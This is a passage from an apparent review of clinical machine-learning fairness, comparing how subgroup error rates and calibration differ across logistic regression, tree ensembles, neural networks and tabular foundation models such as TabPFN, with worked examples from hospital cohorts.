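Few other studies report subgroup error rates for several model classes. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) reviews one by Lucas and colleagues, who predicted readmission within 30 days of colorectal cancer surgery for 112,077 patients in a US registry. False positive and false negative rates differed significantly between racial groups under logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. Even small gaps are statistically significant in a cohort this large, so finding significant gaps under all four models is little evidence of how large they were. Under the four-fifths rule, the models passed for Black patients compared with White patients and failed only for a mixed "Other" category containing less than 6% of the cohort.

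The neural network was the fairest of the four models in the surgical data. In the opioid data, it had the second-largest racial gap for discontinuation in the first period and the largest in the second period. The results from these two cohorts are no reason to expect neural networks to be fairer in general.

Chen, Kuzma and Friedman (2024), in *Identifying low acuity Emergency Department visits with a machine learning approach*, trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models to recognise emergency visits that a less intensive service could have handled. They trained the models on 53,074 visits from a US national survey for 2016 to 2019 and tested them on 9,542 visits from 2020. A visit counted as low acuity if triage staff rated it semi-urgent or nonurgent and the patient had fewer than two diagnostic tests, was not admitted or transferred, and did not die.

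With all predictors included, the overall PPV was 0.64 for logistic regression and XGBoost and 0.61 for the random forest. Under each model, PPV varied by less than 0.10 across age, sex, and racial and ethnic groups. The models did somewhat worse for patients aged 65 and over and for Hispanic patients, and adding race and ethnicity as a predictor changed little. PPV was therefore fairly even across groups for both the linear model and the two tree ensembles.

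However, similar PPV across groups is weak evidence of similar error rates. In the opioid study, PPV was nearly identical for Black and White patients, but FPR differed by at least 25 points. The emergency models may also agree partly because their predictors include diagnostic tests, and the number of tests helps define the outcome. Triage ratings help define it too. The researchers left race out of their main models because staff may rate Black and Hispanic patients as less urgent than they are. If so, all three models would learn that error.

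Other studies report each group's AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports it for seven models of heart attack and stroke in people with type 2 diabetes. For heart attack, all seven had a higher AUC for women than for men. Five had a higher AUC for Black patients than for White patients, while the other two, including a penalized linear model, had a higher AUC for White patients.

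The stroke results were less consistent. The AUC was 0.128 higher for men than for women under XGBoost and 0.110 higher under the random forest, but 0.013 higher for women under the penalized linear model. It was also 0.075 higher for women under a third tree-based method, which fits a single tree, so the direction of the gap didn't depend only on whether the model was tree-based or linear. Small numbers of strokes in some groups could cause such differences and would make an audit of any one model unreliable. Similarly, in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (2023), a study of suicide risk, AUCs varied by race, ethnicity and sex, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped and some were very wide.

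Error rates can also differ widely between groups with similar AUCs. In the opioid study, the AUC for discontinuation was only 0.016 to 0.028 lower for Black patients than for White patients.

| Cohort | Model classes | Groups | Measure | Did the finding hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid treatment, 366,825 episodes | Logistic regression, random forest, boosted trees, network | Race | FPR, TPR | Direction yes, size roughly |
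| Same cohort | Same | Age | FPR, TPR | Oldest group highest in all; order of younger groups and size varied |
| Colorectal surgery, 112,077 patients | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost, network | Race | FPR, false negative rate | Significant gaps in all; size varied |
| Emergency visits, 9,542 tested | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost | Age, sex, race and ethnicity | PPV | Range below 0.10 in all |
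| Type 2 diabetes, heart attack | Seven, linear and tree-based among them | Sex, race | AUC | Direction yes for sex, no for race |
| Type 2 diabetes, stroke | Same | Sex, race | AUC | Direction no for either |

Intensive care is a notable gap in this evidence, even though two large public databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, cover it. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used data from 12 eICU hospitals and several MIMIC-IV admission departments. They trained logistic regression, boosted trees and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, on the same features. But they measured accuracy and AUC by ethnicity, not TPR or FPR, and mainly studied whether data from other hospitals would help.

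Tan and colleagues show how much the training data can matter when the model class stays fixed. At one hospital, adding records from any other hospital made logistic regression more accurate for White and Black patients but less accurate for patients in the "Other" category. They also found that models were less accurate for a group when the share of patients flagged was further from the group's actual event rate. This partly follows from arithmetic. If 20% of a group die and the model flags 5%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. Reporting the difference between the flagged share and the event rate for each model class would help auditors distinguish a gap caused by flagging too few patients from one caused by poor ranking.

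### Audits that check only the best model

Many studies train several model classes, choose the most accurate, and check fairness only for that one. Nobody seems to have counted them, but recent examples are easy to find. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) compares six types of model for predicting death, but its subgroup table covers only XGBoost, which had an AUC of 0.871. The second-best model, LightGBM, had an AUC of 0.869. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2025) compares logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, then reports fairness only for XGBoost. *Designing an explainable algorithm based on XGBoost and genetic algorithm* (2026) compares five models for predicting whether COVID-19 patients need hospital care, and it also appears to report fairness only for XGBoost.

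*Social determinants of healthy aging* (2026) uses All of Us, a large US research cohort, and reports fairness only for its best model, XGBoost, so it can't show whether error-rate gaps hold in other model classes. XGBoost's TPR was 0.34 for Black participants and 0.81 for White participants, a gap of 47 points. The study still found no evidence of bias because it relied on ratios of accuracy and PPV, and accuracy was higher for Black participants than for White participants (0.77 against 0.70).

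The reported figures imply that about 26% of Black participants and 50% of White participants had the outcome, and that their false positive rates were roughly 9% and 40%. The model therefore flagged Black participants far less often, whether or not they had the outcome. Because the base rates differ so much, other model classes would probably show a gap in the same direction. The size of that gap is harder to predict, since in the opioid data the age gap for retention differed by 13 points between logistic regression and a random forest trained on the same records.

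## Does subgroup calibration hold across model classes?

Two models can flag the same patients and still estimate very different risks for them, so equal error rates do not guarantee equal calibration. Linear, tree-based and neural models tend to misestimate risk in different ways, and some of these errors look like differences between patient groups until an analyst corrects the scores.

### Why logistic regression matches group averages

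Logistic regression has a property that the other classes lack. Write yᵢ for patient i's outcome (1 or 0), pᵢ for the predicted risk and xᵢⱼ for the value of predictor j. Fitting without a penalty maximizes the log-likelihood

ℓ = Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The log-odds of pᵢ are a weighted sum of the predictors, so the derivative of ℓ with respect to coefficient j simplifies to Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ. At the maximum this derivative is zero, which gives one "score equation" per coefficient:

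Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0

For the intercept, x is 1 for everyone, so the predicted risks add up to the number of events. For an indicator that is 1 for women and 0 for men, the men's terms are zero, so the women's predicted risks add up to the number of events among women. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the same result for men. Calibration-in-the-large is therefore perfect in the training data for every group whose indicator is in the model, even if the model is otherwise poor.

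The overall calibration slope in the training data is also exactly 1. Multiplying each score equation by its coefficient and adding them up gives Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) × log-odds(pᵢ) = 0, which is the slope regression's score equation for β at α = 0 and β = 1. The slope among women alone need not be 1 unless the model also includes the product of sex with every other predictor. In the earlier example, where the blood marker was unrelated to the outcome in group B, the logistic model predicted the right average risk for that group but had a calibration slope of zero there.

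Indicators for sex and for age over 60 guarantee this equality for women and for the over-60s, but not for women over 60. It also may not hold for new patients, who may differ from the training patients. A penalty breaks the equality even in the training data. If the analyst penalizes λ/2 times the sum of squared coefficients, the right-hand side of the score equation becomes λβⱼ instead of zero. With λ = 1 and a fitted group coefficient of 0.5, the model predicts half an event too few in that group, which hardly matters. With λ = 20 and the same coefficient, it predicts ten too few, an error of 10 percentage points in a group of 100 patients but only 0.1 points in a group of 10,000.

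Matching average risk is a weak test of calibration. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients, but the average distance between predicted and observed risk was somewhat larger for Black patients (0.015) than for the other groups (0.008 to 0.012).

### How forests, boosting and networks distort risks

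A random forest can predict a risk near 0 or 1 only if nearly all its trees do too. Suppose a patient's true risk is 98%. Of 100 trees, 80 predict 98%, but the other 20 split on less useful predictors and predict 60%. The forest predicts 90.4%, because no tree can predict above 100% to offset the low predictions. Averaging therefore pulls predictions towards the middle, which gives a calibration slope above 1. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) describes the reverse effect, in which the trees become more alike and the forest's predictions more extreme when more predictors are available at each split.

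Clinical studies often show the pattern, but not always. For neurological outcome after cardiac arrest, *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* reports calibration slopes of 1.36 for a random forest, 1.00 for logistic regression and 0.96 for XGBoost. *Race/ethnicity, disability, and antenatal depression in the United States* used random forests for Black and White women with and without disabilities. In all four groups, the forests tended to overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. At the very top of the range, they underestimated risk for Black women with disabilities but overestimated it for White women with disabilities.

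Forests can also err in the other direction, depending on how large the trees grow. In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) divide a tree's avoidable error into two parts. Grouping loss arises when patients with different true risks receive the same prediction, and calibration loss arises when that prediction differs from their average risk. Bigger trees usually reduce grouping loss but increase calibration loss, because each leaf holds fewer patients. In a small worked example, though, both losses are higher in the bigger tree. A tree with two leaves has a grouping loss of 0.025 and a calibration loss of 0.005, while one that keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one outcome has losses of 0.12 and 0.29. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that a well-tuned forest did as well as the leading recalibration methods, or better, so a forest's poor calibration may be due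 to poor tuning.

Boosted models become miscalibrated when they are over-trained. Early trees fit real patterns, but later ones increasingly fit noise and push the training patients' scores further towards 0 and 1. The model's scores for new patients are then too extreme, and the calibration slope falls below 1. A small learning rate and early stopping reduce this overfitting.

Networks become overconfident for a similar reason. Raising the predicted risk from 90% to 99% for a patient who has the outcome cuts that patient's log loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights even after the network ranks every training patient correctly. Networks also lack an equivalent of the logistic property for groups. The group indicator acts through the hidden units, so the corresponding equation gives different patients' errors different weights, and a group's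 errors need not add up to zero.

### What recalibration removes

An analyst can correct a distorted score without retraining the model. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) defines post-hoc calibration as a function g that the analyst fits on held-out patients and applies to the finished model's output. The corrected risk is g(f(x)), where f(x) is the original score. Because g depends only on the score, it works for any model class but can remove only some kinds of error.

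Suppose everyone in group A has a true risk of 20% and everyone in group B has a true risk of 5%. Suppose also that an overconfident neural network predicts log-odds that are 25% further from the log-odds of a 10% risk than the true values are, and that a random forest that averages too much predicts log-odds that are 20% closer.

| | True risk | Network | Forest | Either model, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
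| Group A | 20% | 23.4% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Group B | 5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5% |

An audit of the raw scores would show the network overestimating risk for group A and the forest underestimating it, even though both models have learned the same thing about the groups. Applying one correction curve per model to all patients fixes the scores for both groups. Recalibration can therefore undo the effects of excessive averaging, over-training and overconfidence to the extent that they distort everyone's scores in the same way.

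Recalibration with a single function g of the score assigns the same risk to all patients with the same score. If women with a score of 20% have an event rate of 15% and men with that score have a rate of 25%, the 10-point difference remains whichever g is used. Such errors come from missing predictors, a wrong functional form or too few patients. Fitting a separate g for each sex would help with this difference, but not with differences between smaller groups within each sex. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which corrects predictions for many overlapping groups at once.

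Recalibration can also make a good model worse. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) applied five methods to 21 classifiers on public tabular datasets. Platt scaling, which fits a straight line on the log-odds scale, reduced log loss by 9.75% on average but improved it in only 49.8% of cases. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, improved log loss in 67.1% of cases. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a relative of logistic regression, and harmed CatBoost, a boosting package. Some of the harm may come from training on less data, since the analyst has to hold some back to fit g. Applying the same correction to every model class therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

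Shaker and Hüllermeier note that binned measures such as ECE are sensitive to the number of bins. These measures can also give a useless model a good score. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark, a model that predicted the overall event rate for everyone had the best average rank on one such measure. A model class with low calibration error in a subgroup may therefore be failing to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients in that subgroup.

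### Blood clots in hospital patients

The most direct clinical comparison of all three classes is *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* (Ko, French and colleagues, 2026), from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Its models predicted which inpatients would develop a clot in a deep vein or the lungs. They were trained on 132,330 admissions from 2018 to 2020, with 1,187 clots, and tested on 62,546 admissions from January 2021 to June 2022, with 864 clots. The 82 available predictors did not include race or ethnicity.

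The table gives results for the test admissions. The observed risk at a prediction of 2%, the study's threshold for considering treatment, is calculated from the reported slope and intercept.

| Model | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept | Observed risk where the model predicts 2% | Share flagged at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.894 | 0.983 | 0.201 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
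| Random forest | 0.886 | 0.951 | 0.112 | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| XGBoost | 0.893 | 0.971 | 0.191 | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| Deep neural network | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.162 | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| Average of the four | 0.900 | 1.038 | 0.466 | 2.7% | 10.6% |

All the models underestimate risk at the threshold, probably because clots became more common between the two periods, rising from 9.0 to 13.8 per 1,000 admissions. The network's error is the largest, and it underestimated risk for almost everyone. Ko and colleagues interpret the network's low slope as overestimation for high-risk patients and underestimation for low-risk ones, but on the fitted line overestimation begins only at a predicted risk of about 79%, and most predictions were below 10%.

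All four models have slopes below 1, but the average of their predictions (last row of the table) has a slope above 1. The random forest is itself an average and still has a slope of 0.951, so averaging does not always outweigh the effect of fitting noise.

Ko and colleagues then checked calibration by admission type, age, sex, race, ethnicity and history of metastatic cancer. Logistic regression and XGBoost tended to have the subgroup slopes closest to 1. The neural network's slopes were well below 1, both overall and within subgroups. Since the distortion appeared across subgroups, a single recalibration would probably remove much of it. Logistic regression also did well across racial groups, even though the score equations don't guarantee calibration for groups without an indicator in the model.

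The evidence is weak for the smaller groups. The test data contain 643 clots among White patients, 174 among Black patients, 20 among Hispanic patients and 12 among Asian or Pacific Islander patients. If the log-odds of the scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 0.89 implies a standard error for the slope of about 0.02 with 643 events, 0.04 with 174 and 0.17 with 12. The network's overall shortfall of 0.12 would be detectable among Black patients but not among Asian or Pacific Islander patients. That last group had the slope furthest from 1, and Ko and colleagues suggest this may be because the group is small.

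### Subgroups that nobody chose in advance

Ko and colleagues chose their subgroups before the analysis. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* instead searches for miscalibrated subgroups with an "unfairness tree". To test whether calibration varies with age, for example, the method orders patients by age and tracks two running totals, the share of all deaths and the share of all predicted deaths. If patients under 60 account for 20% of deaths but 30% of predicted deaths, the model overestimates their risk relative to that of older patients. The method compares the largest distance between the two totals with the distances it gets after shuffling outcomes and predictions across patients. It splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of differences in calibration, then repeats the search within each group.

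The study applied this to 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a 1990–1993 trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Six models predicted death within 30 days. Four were logistic regressions. Two of these used only age and Killip class, one with an interaction and one without, and the other two used 17 predictors, one with nonlinear terms for age and height. The remaining models were a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each of several predictors, and a random forest. None was a neural network. The study trained the models on 20% of the patients and used the trees to search for subgroups in another 60%.

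Overall discrimination was similar, with AUCs from 0.778 to 0.815. Age, sex, systolic blood pressure and Killip class repeatedly defined subgroups with different calibration, and they also appeared in the trees built to find differences in TPR or PPV. The calibration trees also often split on US enrolment, infarct location, prior cardiovascular disease and time until chest pain eased. The fullest logistic model's predictions were too low for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no prior cardiovascular disease and whose pain took more than an hour to ease, and too high for 5,993 US patients with less severe heart attacks.

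The two simplest models had the most extreme errors. The random forest had the lowest overall calibration slope, 0.927, but more moderate errors in subgroups, so the overall slope is a poor guide to how badly a model fails in particular subgroups.

The models may fail for different patients even though their trees split on the same characteristics. Each model's tree had its own cut-points, and most subgroups combined three or more characteristics. Age and Killip class are also strong predictors of death, and a model with only those two reaches an AUC of 0.778. A model whose predictions are too extreme overestimates risk in old patients, and one whose predictions are too moderate underestimates it, but both trees would split on age. The calibration slopes of 1.086 for the simplest model and 0.927 for the forest make that explanation plausible. A model that predicts 10% too few deaths in every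 group would produce no splits, but a model with the wrong slope would.

### One map of patients for several models

Comparing models is easier when the subgroups stay fixed. Modenesi and colleagues learn subgroups, which they call pockets, from the outcome rather than from any model's errors. They train a random forest on a set-aside part of the data to predict the outcome, and count two patients as similar if many trees put them in the same leaf. They then link each patient to about 30 similar ones and divide the resulting network into clusters, which become the pockets. New patients join the pocket they most resemble. Because the forest can blur an error that follows one strong predictor, a second grouping is based on the predictors that matter most in a penalized linear regression. Both groupings are final before the audit begins, and auditors can use them for any number of models.

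In each pocket, the audit estimates a model's mean error, predicted minus observed. It then subtracts the mean error for one demographic group, such as White patients, from that for another, such as Black patients. Call the result δ. For two models f and f′ on the same patients, the paired gap is

κ = δ(f) − δ(f′)

The observed outcomes cancel in this subtraction, leaving κ equal to the average of f − f′ in one group minus its average in the other. Chance variation in who falls ill therefore does not affect κ, but κ alone cannot show which model is right.

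Modenesi and colleagues applied κ to 48,784 synthetic patient-years from the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. They trained two penalized linear regressions on the same predictors, one for cost and one for the number of chronic conditions, and converted both outputs into a predicted number of conditions. The paired gap between Black and White patients was −0.47 conditions (interval −0.58 to −0.35), meaning that the cost model underestimated Black patients' illness relative to White patients' by about half a condition more than the health model did. In a subgroup of patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, the paired gap was −0.36. Both models are linear, so the choice of target alone produced these differences.

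The commercial score had errors in the same pockets as the cost model. It underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in the hypertension pocket, which held a third of the patient-years, and overestimated it in the four healthier pockets. The audit detected no error in any pocket for the health model. The two cost-based predictions had different errors by sex. The cost model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, whereas the difference for the commercial score was 0.11.

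The second application compared APACHE IVa, an intensive-care mortality score published in 2006, with boosted trees (LightGBM). The audit covered 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals. Modenesi and colleagues trained the boosted trees on other hospitals in the same dataset and then recalibrated them. Errors are in percentage points, and two of the four pockets are named for their patients' typical level of risk.

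| Pocket | APACHE IVa: predicted | Observed | Error (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% | +2.9 (0.9 to 4.8) |
| Low risk, half of stays | 5.4% | 2.4% | +3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | +0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Mostly ventilated | 21.2% | 16.9% | +4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |

A fourth pocket, of neurological patients, could not be tested because it depended too heavily on one hospital. The boosted trees had no detectable error in any of the other three pockets, and in the low-risk pocket the interval ruled out errors larger than 1.1 points. The analysis was exploratory, and in simulations with correlated patients the method produced false positives more often than intended. The low-risk finding holds at a stricter significance level, but the ventilation finding does not.

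APACHE IVa's average predictions in the low-risk and moderate-risk pockets are nearly the same, 5.4% and 5.7%, but the observed rates are 2.4% and 5.4%. A correction based only on the score would therefore have trouble fixing the low-risk predictions without making the moderate-risk predictions worse. The comparison is weaker evidence about model class, because the boosted trees had the advantage of newer data and recalibration. The pockets may also favour the boosted trees, since a forest defined the pockets and boosted trees divide patients in a similar way. The audit found no detectable difference in error between Black and White patients for either model, but it had only enough data to test this in two broad pockets.

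In a third audit, Modenesi and colleagues recalibrated two chest X-ray networks' predictions of fluid around the lungs. The networks had the same architecture but different training data. Before recalibration, their average predictions were 16.1% and 10.6%, against a true rate of about 4%. Afterwards, neither had a detectable overall error on 9,241 new patients. However, their predictions were still too low by 28 and 23 percentage points in one group of 257 images, and too high by 8 and 5 points in a group made up mostly of front-to-back images. The two networks thus made their largest errors on the same groups and in the same direction, and the errors were roughly the same size.

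### Location, direction and size

Few studies compare the calibration of linear and tree-based models on the same patients. Adu Bonsu (2026) does this for predictions of death in intensive care in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*. Adu Bonsu trained a random forest and a logistic regression on the MIMIC-IV database, then tested both on patients from MIMIC-IV and from the 208 hospitals in eICU. The table shows the 10% of the 3,386 cardiac patients whom each model ranked as most at risk.

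| | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted mortality | 44.6% | 25.1% |
| Observed mortality | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Observed ÷ predicted | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Both models underestimate risk for these patients by more than chance would explain. How the models compare depends on whether the underestimate is measured in points or as a ratio. If the two sets of patients were independent, the difference between 9.7 and 15.3 points would be within sampling error, but the difference between ratios of 1.2 and 1.6 would not.

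The direction of a subgroup's miscalibration is the finding most likely to hold across model classes, provided that the cause lies in the data and the analyst has first corrected each model's overall distortion. A rise in the event rate, a missing predictor or a poorly chosen target biases every model's predictions in the same direction. If the overall distortion isn't corrected, an overconfident neural network and a random forest that averages too much can err in opposite directions for the same group.

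The groups affected by calibration errors are less consistent across model classes. Models with the same target and similar information tend to fail for similar patients, as the cost-based scores and the X-ray networks did. But a model with more predictors or newer training data can have no detectable error in a group where another model has a large one. The size of the error does not carry over, so a hospital that finds its logistic regression's predictions 3 points too low for some group should measure the error again after switching to boosted trees.

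These conclusions are weakest for neural networks. Ko and colleagues did not recalibrate the network they tested, and the X-ray audit had no linear or tree-based model for comparison. A study could test whether the network's low subgroup slopes reflect more than general overconfidence by recalibrating all three model classes on the same held-out patients and then comparing their errors in fixed subgroups.

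## Do differences between neural architectures matter, including pretrained tabular models?

Most of the neural networks discussed so far were fitted to one row of data per patient. Hospitals can also use networks that process hourly measurements, networks that process clinical notes, and pretrained models that need no fitting. All are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights step by step, but they have little else in common, so auditing one may reveal little about the others.

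### Five networks on the same intensive-care stays

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, used five neural networks to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data on 43,005 intensive-care stays. About 7% of the patients died. Four of the networks took the data as an hourly sequence. An LSTM carries a memory from one hour to the next, and an IMV-LSTM also learns how much each variable and hour matters. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides filters along the time axis, and a transformer compares all the hours with one another directly. The fifth, AutoInt, accepts only a flat table, so it received summaries such as each measurement's minimum, maximum and mean.

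Meng and colleagues grouped patients by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status and insurance, and computed the AUC in each group. They repeated this for patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer.

| Network | All patients: overall AUC | Lowest group | Smallest group | Cancer patients: overall AUC | Lowest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | 0.900 | 0.832 | 0.882 | 0.795 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
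| TCN | 0.937 | 0.883 | 0.948 | 0.832 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| LSTM | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.932 | 0.842 | 0.726 | 0.777 |
| Transformer | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.839 | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.968 | 0.884 | 0.845 | 0.862 |

Among all patients, the networks with higher overall AUC also did better for their worst-off group, much as Gardner and colleagues found for accuracy. All of the networks were generally better at ranking patients under 55 than older ones. Averaged over the five networks, AUC was lower in groups with higher mortality (a correlation of −0.92). The networks' results may be similar partly because they relied on similar information. By one measure of importance, any two networks shared at least 40 of their 50 most important features, and any two of the sequence models shared at least 44.

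Results for the smallest group are less consistent. Its AUC is below the overall AUC for AutoInt and the LSTM and above it for the other three architectures. This reversal could easily be chance, because the differences are all below 0.02 and the group probably had few deaths. The test set had about 600 deaths, so if the group made up 3% of patients, it would have had about 18, giving its AUC a standard error of nearly 0.04.

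The networks differ much more among cancer patients. AutoInt ranked patients in the smallest group hardly better than chance, while the IMV-LSTM reached 0.862 for the same group. The smallest group fared worst under AutoInt and the TCN, but not under the other three networks. Meng and colleagues report a largest gap of 0.11 among cancer patients, apparently after averaging over the networks, which hides AutoInt's shortfall of 0.249.

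AutoInt may have performed poorly because it did not receive the hourly data. The LSTM and the transformer make a better comparison because they had the same input. Their overall AUCs were the same, and their lowest group AUCs differed by only 0.002 among all patients, but by 0.052 among the much smaller number with cancer. Error rates could still differ widely despite similar AUCs, as they did in the opioid data.

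### Networks that read clinical notes

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) reports gaps in flagging rates that varied by model and dataset. In one collection of notes, all four models flagged Hispanic patients less often than others, by 12 percentage points for a graph neural network, 11 for an LSTM-based model, and 5 and 2 for the other two. The graph neural network and the LSTM-based model flagged women less often than men, by 4 and 2 points, while the other two flagged women more often, by 3 points each. On notes from MIMIC-IV, all four flagged women slightly more often than men.

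The graph network shows the risk of choosing an architecture by its overall performance. On MIMIC-IV it had the best AUC for both sexes and for every racial group except Asian patients, for whom its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. There may well have been few Asian patients, but a hospital would still have no evidence that the model worked for them.

Which remedies work can also depend on the architecture. Tan and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which outside records to add to a hospital's training data: raise a group's share of the data, add more patients from that group, or use records from the most similar hospitals. With an LSTM, all three rules helped predict accuracy gains for Black patients but not for other groups, and this pattern did not recur across model classes.

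### How a tabular foundation model predicts

A tabular foundation model is trained almost entirely before the hospital is involved. TabPFN, the best-known example, is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables generated from random causal models, in which some columns influence others. In each table, some of the outcomes were hidden, and the transformer learned to predict them from the remaining rows. Its weights stay fixed after this pretraining.

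The hospital still needs patients with known outcomes. It supplies their records as "context", together with the new patient's features, and the network returns a risk in a single pass. Researchers call this in-context learning. The network approximates a Bayesian average over possible mechanisms m that could have produced the hospital's table D:

Pr(Y = 1 | x, D) = Σ Pr(Y = 1 | x, m) × Pr(m | D)

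Mechanisms get more weight if they fit the hospital's records well or were common in the artificial tables. Suppose 6 of the 10 context patients in a subgroup had the outcome. A tree with a leaf for that subgroup would predict 60%. A Bayesian model whose prior counts as much as 20 patients with a 30% event rate would predict (6 + 6)/(10 + 20) = 40%. With 600 events among 1,000 patients, the Bayesian model would predict 59%.

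TabPFN's disparities are therefore most likely to differ from a fitted model's in small groups, where the artificial tables have the most influence. That influence could help by damping noise or harm by erasing a real difference. The context limit can make small groups even smaller. If the software samples 5,000 rows from a large table, a group with 1% of the patients contributes about 50. Like other networks, TabPFN lacks logistic regression's guarantee about group averages. In large groups, all good models should approach the same true risks. A biased outcome in the context will bias TabPFN's predictions too.

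### TabPFN against fitted models

In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested whether causal pretraining reduces group disparities. They compared TabPFN, with and without fine-tuning on each dataset, with logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer. They used four datasets: heart disease (303 patients), bank customers (5,000), law students (about 21,000) and the Adult income data (about 48,000).

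The study reports that TabPFN was fairer in small samples. With 500 Adult records, its statistical parity difference was clearly below those of the conventional models. As the training data grew, TabPFN's equalized odds difference rose moderately on Adult and fluctuated on the law data. Changes beyond 5,000 training records cannot be due to more context, because TabPFN never received more than 5,000 records at once.

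The small-sample advantage did not recur in the study's second experiment. With unbiased samples of 500 Adult records, TabPFN's statistical parity difference was 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the forest and 0.13 for logistic regression.

That experiment tested covariate shift by making some people less likely to enter the training data. In the heart data, for example, Liu and colleagues removed 70% of women with high cholesterol, as if these women had avoided care. The table gives the equalized odds difference after training on an unbiased sample and on a biased one, averaged over two protected attributes and five runs.

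| Model | Heart | Bank | Law | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.43 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.27 | 0.25 → 0.37 |
| Random forest | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.50 → 0.39 | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Neural network | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| TabPFN | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.49 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned TabPFN | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.34 |

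On three of the four datasets, the biased sample moved the gap in the same direction under every model, widening it on Adult and narrowing it on the bank and law data. After the shift, the TabPFN models had the smallest gaps on the heart and bank data. Liu and colleagues report that they also had the smallest gap on the law data, but in their table the random forest does. Their overall conclusion that causal pretraining improves fairness moderately and inconsistently is consistent with these results.

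The heart results need particular caution. Each training sample had 500 records, but the dataset has only 303 patients, so some patients must appear more than once. If copies of a patient are in both the context and the test set, a model that compares new patients with known ones can find the match. That might explain why TabPFN reached an accuracy of 0.98 with the unbiased heart samples while logistic regression reached 0.86, and it might also explain TabPFN's small gaps.

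### Changing the context

An analyst has to train a model to add a fairness constraint, but can change the examples it is given without training it. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) tested three ways of changing the examples on eight datasets. Drawing equal numbers from each group made little difference.

Correlation removal, which shifts each feature until it no longer correlates linearly with the protected attribute, often made predictions less fair. It raised the equal opportunity difference between the sexes from 0.055 to 0.274 in TabPFN's predictions of income in Alabama. The shift had revealed people's sex, which TabPFN could now recover with 100% accuracy. For example, if half the people are women and they are 1.4 years older on average, the method subtracts 0.7 from each woman's age and adds 0.7 to each man's.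 Ages recorded in whole years then end in .3 for women and .7 for men. Shifting only the context and leaving new cases unchanged cut this accuracy to 54% and made the predictions fairer than with no correction.

The best method kept only context examples whose protected attribute another model could not predict confidently. On the income data, it lowered the statistical parity difference from 0.142 to 0.089 and accuracy from 80.8% to 80.1%. The equal opportunity difference fell on only five of the eight datasets, although Kenfack and colleagues say the method improves fairness consistently. On a health survey about diabetes, that difference rose from 0.018 to 0.032, a change within the reported noise.

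The study also compared TabPFN with two other foundation models, TabICL and TabDPT. Without any correction, none of the three was consistently the fairest across datasets. TabDPT was trained on real tables rather than artificial ones, but its disparities were often no larger than the others'.

### Building fairness into pretraining

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, changed the pretraining instead. Their model, FairTFM, learns from artificial tables in which one randomly chosen column plays the part of the protected attribute. The network has one output for the outcome and another for that attribute, and training minimizes

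loss = error on the outcome + λ × error on the attribute

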